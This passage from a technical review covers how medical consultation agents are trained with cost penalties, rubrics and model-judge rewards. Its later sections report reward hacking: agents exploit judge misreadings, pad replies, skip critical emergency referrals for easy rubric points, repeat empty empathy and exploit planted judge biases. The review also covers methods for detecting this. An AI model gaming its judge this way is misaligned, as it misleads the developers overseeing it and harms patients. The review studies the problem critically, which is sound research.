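The charge saved another 9%. It also came with a loss of 1 point, which could easily be due to chance with about 240 test patients. In MedAction, which has no charge, training raised the estimated cost per case from $841 to $1,011 and accuracy on the same 100 cases from 46% to 70%.

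LA-CDM scales its test charges so that ordering every test would cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis. The listed prices add up to $9,890, so the charge is 13% of that reward for a CT and 49% for an MRI. An MRI that raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points therefore loses reward on average, unless the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is at least about four times the reward for a correct one. The paper's conclusion that ordering more tests is always better if they help the agent reach the correct diagnosis holds only when the agent can be sure that they will help. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) instead divides each price by that of the most expensive test and multiplies the total by an adjustable weight, which makes the trade-off easier to see and change.

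The agent orders a test less often when the penalty for it rises. When the researchers raised the penalty for a complete blood count to 10, with every other penalty between 0 and 1, the share of patients for whom it ordered one fell from 19.2% to 2.5%. Its average F1 score across the four diseases also fell, from 81.3 to 77.8. LA-CDM can save money only by skipping tests that the doctors ordered, and it cannot discover that a cheaper test they overlooked would have been better.

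Peng and colleagues apply the penalties to individual decisions. Where the agent's next step is uncertain, their method plays out short continuations from its most likely choices and scores each by whether the diagnosis is correct, minus penalties for the number of tests, their price and requests for unavailable tests. If continuations after a CT average 0.7 and those after an ultrasound average 0.8, the CT receives −0.05 and the ultrasound +0.05, their differences from the mean of 0.75. They report better accuracy with fewer and cheaper tests on MIMIC-IV and two other datasets.

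Careful prompting can also cut costs without training. In MAI-DxO, the system that Nori and colleagues tested on their benchmark, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one picks tests that distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to tests that are poor value, and one checks the panel's work. An optional budget lets the panel cancel tests after seeing the estimated price.

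| System | Correct diagnosis (%) | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The physicians were generalists who could not look anything up or consult colleagues, so their score is a poor guide to what a hospital would achieve. The comparison between the versions of o3 is more useful. With a budget, the panel cut costs by 69% without losing accuracy. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the simple prompt, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, spent $3,431 on a brain MRI and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first, confirmed the answer with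 a targeted test and spent $795.

That saving is much larger than the 9% from LA-CDM's charge, although o3 had more waste to cut and the cases were very different. Researchers should therefore credit training with savings only if the trained agent beats the same model given a cost-conscious prompt. The benchmark also contains no healthy patients or harmless complaints, so it can't measure how often either kind of system would order expensive tests for people who need none.

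## Scoring the whole consultation with rubrics and model judges

The rewards in the previous sections mostly check a diagnosis, count facts or compare tests with a record. A good clinician also asks about anything that would make a treatment dangerous, explains the plan clearly and notices when the patient is frightened. These qualities have no answer key, so developers use a language model to judge them, usually with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for the consultation.

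### From a list of criteria to a number

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, give each criterion a weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for behaviour the agent should avoid. For each criterion, the judge decides only whether the consultation meets it. The reward is

R = (w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + P) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and aᵢ is 1 if the consultation meets it and 0 if not. P is the total size of the negative weights, which puts the lowest possible reward at 0 and the highest at 1.

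A short rubric for the woman with swollen lips might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Asks for the exact name of her blood pressure medicine | 10 |
| Asks whether she has trouble breathing | 8 |
| Asks whether relatives have had unexplained swelling | 3 |
| Tells her to keep taking the medicine | −9 |

An agent that asks the first two questions and avoids the bad advice scores (10 + 8 + 9) / 30, or 0.90. An agent that avoids the bad advice but asks only the second and third questions still scores 0.67, even though it never learns about the lisinopril. In a weighted sum, points for less important items can make up for missing the decisive question.

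OpenAI's HealthBench made this kind of scoring a standard way to test medical models. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 doctors. Users can break down its results by seven themes, such as emergency referrals and seeking context, or by five axes, such as accuracy and completeness. The model under test writes only the next reply in each conversation, so HealthBench can show whether a model recognises that it needs more information, but not whether it can take a complete history.

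### Doctor-R1

The agent in *Doctor-R1* receives a process reward after every turn and an outcome reward at the end. For the process reward, a model judge scores each turn from −5 to 5 on eight qualities. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy have a weight of 1.0 each, information gathering 0.8, completeness and agreement with an expert standard 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. Dividing the weighted sum by its maximum of 31 gives a reward between −1 and 1.

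Serious failures override this calculation. A negative score for safety sets the reward to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75. For example, a turn that scores −1 on safety and 5 on everything else would get 0.81 from the weighted sum alone, but the override sets its reward to −1. A turn that triggers no override can score no lower than about −0.52, so an unsafe turn always scores worse than one that is only cold and unhelpful.

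The outcome reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. *Doctor-R1* describes the agent's goal as maximising the cumulative reward. If that means a plain sum, ten turns that each earn 0.6 would add 6 points, while a correct diagnosis would add only 1. The judge's scores for the turns would then far outweigh the diagnosis, and the agent could gain by prolonging the consultation up to its ten-turn limit.

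When a turn earns a high reward, the system also stores the situation, what the agent did and the reward. In a new consultation, it finds 30 similar, well-rewarded examples, reorders them with a more precise model, and removes weaker examples and those that nearly duplicate the current situation. It then adds the best two to the agent's prompt. In one case, the parents of a four-year-old describe crying fits and say he does not answer when called. The system retrieves a case of tinnitus and poor concentration, and the agent asks about the boy's hearing, which leads to the correct diagnosis of hearing impairment.

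The table shows the effect of removing the process reward or the store. MAQuE is a benchmark of conversations with simulated patients, and its coverage score measures how much of the relevant information the agent's questions cover.

| Version | HealthBench | MAQuE accuracy | MAQuE coverage | MAQuE empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 49 | 33.5 | 43.2 |
| No process reward | 32.6 | 52 | 36.1 | 63.2 |
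| No experience store | 31.7 | 56 | 34.5 | 82.2 |
| Full method | 36.3 | 60 | 38.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4.1, for comparison | 31.2 | 60 | 46.0 | 75.2 |

Training more than doubled the empathy score but raised coverage by only 5 points, leaving coverage well below GPT-4.1's. Every MAQuE accuracy is a whole percentage, which suggests that there were only 100 test cases. With so few, the 8 points attributed to the process reward could be chance. Training also raised the agent's score on 200 MedQA exam questions from 63.5% to 83.5%. Those questions already include the information needed to answer them, so part of the agent's progress elsewhere probably comes from answering better.

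The evidence for the safety override is thin. Removing it raised the number of unsafe responses from four to nine in 500 HealthBench cases (0.8% to 1.8%), as counted by the researchers' own evaluator. Removing the weights for empathy and humility had a clearer effect, lowering the score on HealthBench's communication theme from 47.2 to 39.4.

The results for the store are harder to interpret. *Doctor-R1* reports that choosing examples by similarity alone works less well than also filtering by reward and novelty. But all 13 scores for the similarity-only version are identical to those listed elsewhere for an agent trained with PPO, so at least one of the two rows is doubtful. Supplying random examples lowered the HealthBench score to 22.0, below the untrained model's, which suggests that the agent follows the examples even when they are irrelevant. Two physicians judged 84% of the examples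 the agent normally retrieves clinically helpful and none harmful.

### Generated rubrics in Baichuan-M2

Writing a rubric by hand for every case would be too expensive for large-scale training, so Baichuan-M2, a 32B medical model, was trained with rubrics from another model, a rubric generator. Medical experts chose the qualities to assess, selected suitable criteria from a language model's drafts and assigned the weights. The generator learned from the resulting rubrics and an expanded set based on them.

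To test the generator, the developers compared its rubrics with the experts' choices for 100 cases and found 92.7% agreement. This test is lenient because two criteria counted as consistent if they assessed the same general quality. For example, a criterion about smoking could count as consistent with one about recent travel because both assess the logic of the questioning, even though only one might matter for the patient.

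During dialogue training, M2 talks to a simulated patient. The system takes a slice of the conversation, generates a rubric for that moment and scores M2's next reply. This greatly simplifies credit assignment, since each reward belongs to a single message, but it means that training depends on the rubric generator to identify what the doctor should ask next. When the woman with swollen lips mentions "a blood pressure pill", M2 learns to ask for its name only if the rubric rewards that question. Scoring whole consultations by their results would let an agent discover useful questions that the rubrics omit.

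Rubrics also encourage models to write long answers in an attempt to satisfy every criterion. For its training on single replies, *Baichuan-M2* adds a bonus of 4/√L to the rubric score, where L is the response's length in tokens. A response of 400 tokens gets 0.2 and one of 1,600 gets 0.1. The model can't gain by writing short, poor answers, because responses scoring in the bottom fifth of their group get no bonus, and no response gets one until the score at that cut-off passes a quality threshold.

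M2 scored 34.7 on the hard part of HealthBench. At the time, the only other model above 32 was GPT-5, at 46.2. M2 also scored highest of the compared models on seeking context. These results cover single replies, so they are weak evidence of how M2 manages a whole consultation.

*Doctor-R1* reports an overall score of 33.2 for M2 on 500 English HealthBench cases, much lower than the 60.1 that *Baichuan-M3* reports on HealthBench. The choice of cases may explain some of the difference. But 33.2 is also higher than M2's score on any of the seven themes in the same table, the best of which is 28.2. An average cannot exceed its largest component, so the claim that the smaller Doctor-R1 agent beats M2 rests on unreliable figures.

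### Four stages in Baichuan-M3

M3, the successor to M2, trains on consultations divided into four stages: inquiry, differential diagnosis, tests and final diagnosis. Each stage has its own instructions and reward. A verifier scores the result of each stage, and only consultations that score above a threshold continue to the next stage.

This gate keeps the later stages from learning to diagnose from a poor history. It may also keep them from learning to recognise a poor history, because a consultation that misses the decisive fact should never reach them. Separate rewards make credit assignment easier, but a question in the inquiry stage can earn its full reward even if the answer has no effect on the diagnosis.

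Within a stage, an algorithm called SPAR penalises individual exchanges. The whole attempt first receives a rubric score R. A verifier then checks each exchange for problems such as repetition or a safety risk and assigns a factor γ, which is 1 if it finds none. The exchange's advantage is

A = (γR − mean) / std,

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group's scores before any penalties.

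The four consultations in the section on GRPO scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. An unobjectionable exchange in the best one has an advantage of +1.41. A repeated question, with a factor of about 0.1, has its score reduced to 0.09 and its advantage to (0.09 − 0.6) / 0.212, or −2.40, so training discourages it even though the consultation went well. A stiffly worded question, with a factor of about 0.9, still has an advantage of +0.99. As the group's scores become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and such minor flaws have a larger effect on the advantage.

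SPAR's factor can only lower an exchange's advantage, so it can penalize bad questions but can't give extra credit to the best ones. In a successful consultation, the question about lisinopril would get the same credit as a harmless but useless question about smoking.

*Baichuan-M3* compares SPAR with two simpler rewards. Training with GRPO on a single score for each consultation steadily raised the rubric score but produced more repeated questions. Subtracting a repetition penalty from that single score reduced repetition but made the questioning much less logical. SPAR reduced repetition and kept the questions coherent, with GPT-5 judging both.

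The developers measured M3's questioning on their own benchmark, ScanBench. Each of its 303 cases has a checklist, with an average of 29 items, about half of them marked critical. GPT-4.1 checks which items the conversation covers. M3 scored 74.9 for inquiry, compared with 62.5 for GPT-5.2-High, and beat a group of experienced hospital doctors by more than 20 points. On questions that identify urgent risks, M3 scored 75.8, compared with 40.1 for the doctors.

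These scores show that M3 covers more of a long checklist, which is close to what its inquiry rubrics reward. A doctor who recognises the disease after ten well-chosen questions loses marks for the remaining items. M3 also ranked first for choosing tests (72.1) and for the final diagnosis (74.4), so its thoroughness did not make its diagnoses worse. However, the released model combines several separately trained specialists, so its lead over other models does not measure the effect of the four-stage training alone.

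M3's training for health advice adds a check on facts. A separate system splits each response into individual claims and searches medical sources for evidence. The total reward is

R = R_task + λR_fact,

where R_task is the rubric score and R_fact is a negative number that reflects the share of refuted or uncertain claims, with more weight on those central to the response. The factor λ is close to 0 when the rubric score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. A response that already satisfies the rubric therefore loses the most for false claims. With this term, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score slipped from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, applying a fixed penalty at every quality level reduced false claims by a similar amount but severely damaged the model's reasoning.

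### How ResidencyRL rewards a complete consultation

Liévin and colleagues score the whole encounter, including the documents the agent submits at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges it on 26 scales and knows the true diagnosis. It considers different topics in separate calls, so that a warm manner is less likely to influence the score for drug safety. Most scales run from 1 to 5, which the system converts to a range from 0 to 1 before averaging them within six areas:

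| Area | Weight | Most it can add to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Management, such as urgency, tests, treatment and follow-up | 3/9 | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | 0.67 |
| Completeness of the history | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Communication | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Clinical notes | 1/9 | 0.33 |
| Conversational style | 1/9 | 0.33 |

The weighted average multiplied by 3 gives a positive score of up to 3. The system then subtracts penalties:

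| Problem | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Recommends something contraindicated or harmful | 3 |
| Invents clinical information | 2 |
| Reveals the clinician's internal plan to the patient | 2 |
| Causes another safety problem | 1 |
| Misses a red flag (adversarial cases only) | 3 |
| Rates the case as less urgent than it is (adversarial cases only) | 3 |
| Misses a critical screening question (adversarial cases only) | 2 |
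| Makes a formatting error or fails to end the encounter properly | 0.5 |
| Reaches 30 turns | 0.1, rising to 1.0 at 40 turns |

Adversarial cases also have a 3-point penalty for actions that the case explicitly rules out. One missed red flag cancels a perfect positive score, and because the total penalty is capped at 3, further mistakes in that consultation add no penalty.

The turn penalty's effect on exhaustive lists of symptoms depends on its size relative to the reward for a more complete history. Raising one of the four history scales by a point adds about 0.02 to the reward. Before turn 30, questions carry no penalty, so even this small improvement is worth pursuing. After that, each extra turn lowers the reward by 0.09, which is more than the agent would gain by raising all four scales by a point.

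The median conversation grew from about 18 turns to 23 in the first 100 training steps, and the longest typical conversations grew from 24 to 32. Completeness of the history was the weakest area at the start and improved fastest, mostly within 75 steps. The score for clinical notes reached its ceiling almost immediately, while communication was still improving slowly when training ended.

### Results under the training rubric

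Liévin and colleagues first tested the agent on 200 general and 200 adversarial cases that were new to it, using the same rubric and judge as in training. Besides the gains in diagnosis and red flags described earlier, they found these changes:

| Measure | General: before | General: after | Adversarial: before | Adversarial: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall management (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.52 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
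| Responding to emotions (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.74 | 3.57 |
| Social and lifestyle history (1 to 5) | 1.31 | 2.64 | 1.57 | 2.67 |
| Exposure history (1 to 5) | 2.27 | 3.39 | 3.73 | 4.40 |
| Missed a critical question | | | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Took a contraindicated action | | | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | | | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The agent learned to ask about subjects that the original model mostly ignored. But it missed a critical question in more than 40% of the adversarial cases, despite a 2-point penalty each time. It underestimated urgency no less often than before training, though there were only eight such cases to begin with, so the rate had little room to fall. The reduction in contraindicated actions could be due to chance.

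A further comparison suggests that longer conversations don't fully explain the trained agent's improvement. The researchers gave the original model five of the best conversations from training as examples in its prompt. It averaged 22.3 turns, more than the trained agent's 19.9, but its histories were less complete by the trained agent's own rubric. It scored 0.52 for completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the trained agent and 0.40 for the original model without examples.

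Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that testing the agent with the rubric used in training mainly shows that it learned to maximise its reward. They did not train versions with parts of the reward removed, so it is unclear which scales or penalties produced the improvement.

### Results from other judges and benchmarks

The most independent judges were board-certified clinicians, who compared conversations from the original and trained models without knowing which was which. Both models ran inside AMIE, Google's research system for medical consultations, which its developers had tuned for the original model. The clinicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 cases and the original in 10.3%. The trained model won 90.7% of the comparisons for completeness of information gathering and 66.0% for diagnosis. It won 42.3% for the safety of the management plan, and most of the rest were ties.

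In one of these cases, a woman with ten months of abdominal symptoms demanded surgery for a fistula, an abnormal passage between organs. The original model accepted her account and never asked whether she might be pregnant. The trained agent questioned her until she admitted that nobody had found a fistula, and it kept asking about pregnancy when she avoided the subject.

This is good evidence that the agent did not just learn to get high scores from Gemini as a judge. But Gemini still simulated the patients, and the clinicians compared transcripts rather than patients' outcomes. A transcript that looks thorough may impress a reader even when some of the questions could not have changed the decision.

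Oncologists also reviewed 100 cancer consultations, a specialty absent from the training cases. They found the trained agent's histories more targeted and its plans clearer, but it often asked several questions in one turn, which could overwhelm a patient and lead to incomplete answers. The reward may have encouraged this, since it penalizes turns rather than questions and the simulated patient sometimes answered two questions at once despite its instructions.

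Other tests replaced the training rubric but kept an automatic judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge on AMIE's benchmark of 120 patients seen over three visits. The trained model scored 88.4% for management reasoning, compared with 80.1% for the original model, and 92.2% for patient communication, compared with 83.7%. The combined score for diagnosis and management hardly changed, from 90.4% to 90.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

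AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD instead measure whether the agent reaches a known diagnosis:

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, 215 exam cases | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| AgentClinic, 200 hospital cases | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| CRAFT-MD, full vignette, free response | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| CRAFT-MD, conversation, free response | 58.1 | 62.8 |
| CRAFT-MD, full vignette, multiple choice | 94.2 | 93.7 |
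| CRAFT-MD, conversation, multiple choice | 82.4 | 84.0 |

Neither AgentClinic gain was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.08). On the hospital cases, the agent used 15.8 turns instead of 11.2. Liévin and colleagues also describe the CRAFT-MD gains as not significant, but the gain for free responses after a conversation may be real, because the error margins barely overlap.

On CRAFT-MD, free-response accuracy rose by 4.7 points when the agent had to question the patient and by 3.2 points when it read the full vignette, so the gap between the two conditions narrowed only from 23.2 points to 21.7. In multiple choice, the gap narrowed from 11.8 points to 9.7. Most of the free-response gain seems to come from using the facts better rather than from better questioning, and the agent still loses most of the accuracy that the original model lost by having to ask for the facts.

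## How optimising for a model judge goes wrong

A model judge's score can rise while the agent's work stays the same or gets worse. The judge may misread a criterion and give credit for something the agent did not do. The rubric may omit something important, so even a perfect judge would not score it. Or the scoring formula may let points for easy criteria offset the failure to meet a critical one, as with the lisinopril question in the previous section's example rubric.

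Most of the evidence on these faults comes from experiments on single replies to medical questions. No patient answers the reply, so the experiments do not directly test how a model questions patients.

### When the judge misreads a criterion

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then judged the same replies by the same criteria. On the untrained model's replies, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

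Training can make a judge's errors more common, because it reinforces replies that the judge credits by mistake. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the agent's replies every 25 training steps and picked out the criteria that the training judge had rejected at the previous check but now accepted. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If an agent gains credit for criteria with weights of 10, 8, 3 and 3, and the whole panel rejects the 8 and one of the 3s, the rate is 11/24, or 46%.

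The rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, the agent trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The agent trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

Part of the rise in the rate may come from real improvements running out, rather than from the agent exploiting the judge more. For example, if false credits stay at ten while real ones fall from 15 to five, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Either way, the training score kept rising after the agent had stopped improving, so a developer relying on it would have had no warning.

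Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their medical and science runs into three types. The last column illustrates each type using the case of the woman with swollen lips.

| Error | Share | What the judge accepts | Possible example in a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial match | 36.0% | Part of a criterion that requires several things | The criterion requires the drug's name and start date, and the agent asks only for the name |
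| Implied content | 34.6% | Something the reply never states | The agent asks "anything else I should know?" and gets credit for asking about medicines |
| Loose match | 29.4% | The right topic without the specific point | The agent asks whether she has high blood pressure, not what she takes for it |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The agents seem to have benefited from ordinary careless reading, which a better judge does less often, rather than from finding unusual ways to exploit the judge.

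### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the agent's prompt, let it write several replies, and measure how probable the agent finds those replies with and without the rubric in view. The *self-internalization gap* is

Δ = average of [log P(reply | question) − log P(reply | question, rubric)],

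where both log-probabilities are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, because seeing the rubric makes these replies more likely. If a reply averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. As the agent learns to answer as if it could see the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

With the weaker judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the judge's score kept rising almost to the end. In all four runs, two in medicine and two in science, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

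However, the gap measures only how fully the agent has learned the rubric, so it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the replies showed clear signs of having got worse.

### What the rubric leaves out

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged that run's replies with the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

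Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500, criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a format or a safety message, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether the content is correct, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. After training, replies met 42.5% of the criteria in the first group, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of those in the second, down from 51.6%. Safety messages alone accounted for 8.4% of the weight, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), and a model can earn those points by adding a stock disclaimer.

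The imbalance is hard to avoid because a doctor can list the facts a good reply should contain, but not every way a reply might mislead. Still, Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

### One referral and nine easy points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes most of the problem to the weighted sum. Suppose a patient has an emergency and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. One requires a clear instruction to go to hospital now. The other nine are easy to satisfy. Four concern the emergency, such as explaining what to bring, and five are general advice, such as drinking enough water.

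The table compares the weighted sum with two alternatives. The grouped version puts the referral and its four related criteria in one group and the five pieces of general advice in another, and a group counts only if the reply meets all five of its criteria. In the veto version, a reply without the referral scores zero.

| Reply | Weighted sum | Two groups | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral and the four related criteria | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
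| No referral, all nine easy criteria | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No referral, only the general advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All ten criteria | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If GRPO compares two replies of each kind, the weighted sum gives those with the referral an advantage of −1 and those without it +1, so training discourages sending the patient to hospital. Grouping makes all four rewards equal, so the comparison provides no training signal. The veto reverses the signs of the advantages. Tripling the weight of the referral in the weighted sum would not be enough, because the reply without it would still score 0.75 against 0.58. The referral would need more than five times the weight of an easy criterion for the reply that includes it to score higher.

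The referral is also harder to learn, because deciding that a patient needs a hospital takes clinical judgement. A language model can add a reminder to drink water to any reply without such judgement.

### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this argument by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria each. It reports two scores, both assigned by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

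The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of care. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the reply delays urgent care.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
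| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus one appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The replies also became about four times as long. A version with much shorter replies did little better, so length was not the main problem.

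One test prompt reads "My baby has a fever." The agent trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One requires that any emergency referral not be too wordy or indirect. The other requires the reply to ask for the information needed to tell whether the baby needs emergency care, or to explain what to do in each likely situation. ProRubric's agent met both, though it still wrote 5,277 characters.

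A simpler test showed the incentive before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's replies to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Under the weighted sum, naming a rubric item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the reward by 2.2 points and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 2.2, so an agent could still replace the recommendation with an unexplained rubric item without losing reward.

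ProRubric allows this because it adds the groups' scores together. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it sorts 32 criteria with a total weight of 233 into four groups. Recognising the emergency has a weight of 59, and the list of possible diagnoses has 118. A reply that fails the emergency group but satisfies the other three still scores 174/233, or 0.75. This may help explain why ProRubric's agent remains 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness.

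The measured damage depends heavily on the judge. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the weighted sum's measured loss of appropriateness was 8 points instead of 28, so a developer relying on such a judge would have missed most of the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings agreed with physicians' ratings nearly as well as an average physician's did. It also created ProRubric's groups, but groups from a different model gave a similar result.

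### Two explanations for the decline

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics omit, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the criteria are combined. The experiments in the table suggest that both matter.

The word-for-word grouping is the cleanest test of the weighted sum because it changes no criterion. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. Asking the judge for one overall score recovered 10.7 points, but some of that gain may come from the judge also marking down faults that the rubric omits.

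Adding one criterion to the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping. The criterion requires the reply to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The physicians' criteria cover similar things, so some of this gain may come from training on something very like the test. Combining the criterion with ProRubric recovered 17.1 points, more than either did alone.

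The paper concludes that the method of combining criteria largely decides whether training helps. That seems too strong for medicine, where the agent finished 11 points below the untrained model even with both repairs. The conclusion has even less support for science questions, where word-for-word grouping recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost.

### Planting a bias to see when the agent finds it

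A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one an agent is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced one bias at a time by adding 0.5 to the ordinary judge's score whenever a reply showed a chosen feature. They also tracked the ordinary score separately to see when it diverged from the biased one. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B trained on HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 42.8.

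| Planted preference | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 |
| Phrases that wish the user well | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise for the reply itself | 460 | 36.1 |

The agents did not exploit a fourth preference, for a rigid format. Wang and colleagues found that agents exploit a bias sooner when the feature it favours already tends to appear in good answers. Early in training, good wishes were about equally common in good and poor replies. The odds of self-praise were about 40% lower in good replies, so ordinary training initially worked against self-praise.

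They also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of the exploitation. It has access to the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early replies with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrows down when it appeared. Over six runs, including three on general instructions, its estimates of the start were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed the exploitation in three runs. Each of the six runs contained a single strong bias, so the comparison does not measure false alarms or show how well the agent would separate several biases.

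### When judges disagree

A model can also learn different behaviour from the same rubric when the judge changes. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4B model separately with each of five judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

An accurate judge can still encourage padding. Training with GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, raised the share of replies that reached 4,000 characters from 4% to 97%. The trained model scored 0.322 on HealthBench when it had plenty of space, but only 0.208 on a sample of 1,000 questions with a tight length limit, where the untrained model scored 0.266. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty halved the average reply length and slightly raised the score.

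Averaging two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307, between the scores from using each judge alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of replies on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. With a different pair of judges, adding extra weight for the more confident one raised it to 0.364, the best result in the study.

The filter's benefit varies with the cut-off in a way that is hard to explain. On the 1,000-question sample, the score was 0.314 with every reply included, 0.273 with 2% left out and 0.330 with 5% left out. Removing 2% of replies should not lower the score so much, so chance differences between training runs may be large. Liu and colleagues also warn that the filter could discard a reply in which one judge correctly spotted a danger that the other missed. If the filter were applied to a consultation, it would discard the whole conversation, and training could not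 use it to discourage the dangerous step.

### What carries over to questioning

The problem with presence criteria should apply almost directly to *checklist questions*. Much of a rubric for history-taking consists of items like "Asks about smoking", which reward the agent simply for asking a question. An agent can ask about smoking regardless of what the patient has said, but it needs clinical reasoning to realise that it should ask a patient with swollen lips which blood pressure pill they take.

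Consultations offer some protection against gaming the judge that single replies don't, but only if the reward also depends on the diagnosis and not just on a rubric for the history. A question that scores well with the judge but doesn't reveal the patient's decisive fact makes a wrong diagnosis more likely, so asking it can lower the agent's reward. However, GRPO spreads that penalty over the whole conversation.

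Padding probably takes a different form too. An agent can cover more of the rubric by putting several questions into one message, as the *ResidencyRL* agent often did, rather than by writing longer advice.

*Token empathy* can raise an agent's reward when a judge scores every turn. *Doctor-R1* reports that early in training its agent sometimes repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score while providing little information. Under its scoring formula, raising empathy from 0 to 5 adds about 0.08 to the reward for a turn. If the turn rewards are summed, doing this in ten turns adds about 0.8, nearly as much as a correct diagnosis. The overrides for unsafe or inaccurate turns, which *Doctor-R1* describes as its most important defence, don't cover empathetic statements that are safe and accurate but uninformative. That the habit appeared early fits Wang and colleagues' finding, since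 good clinicians do express sympathy.

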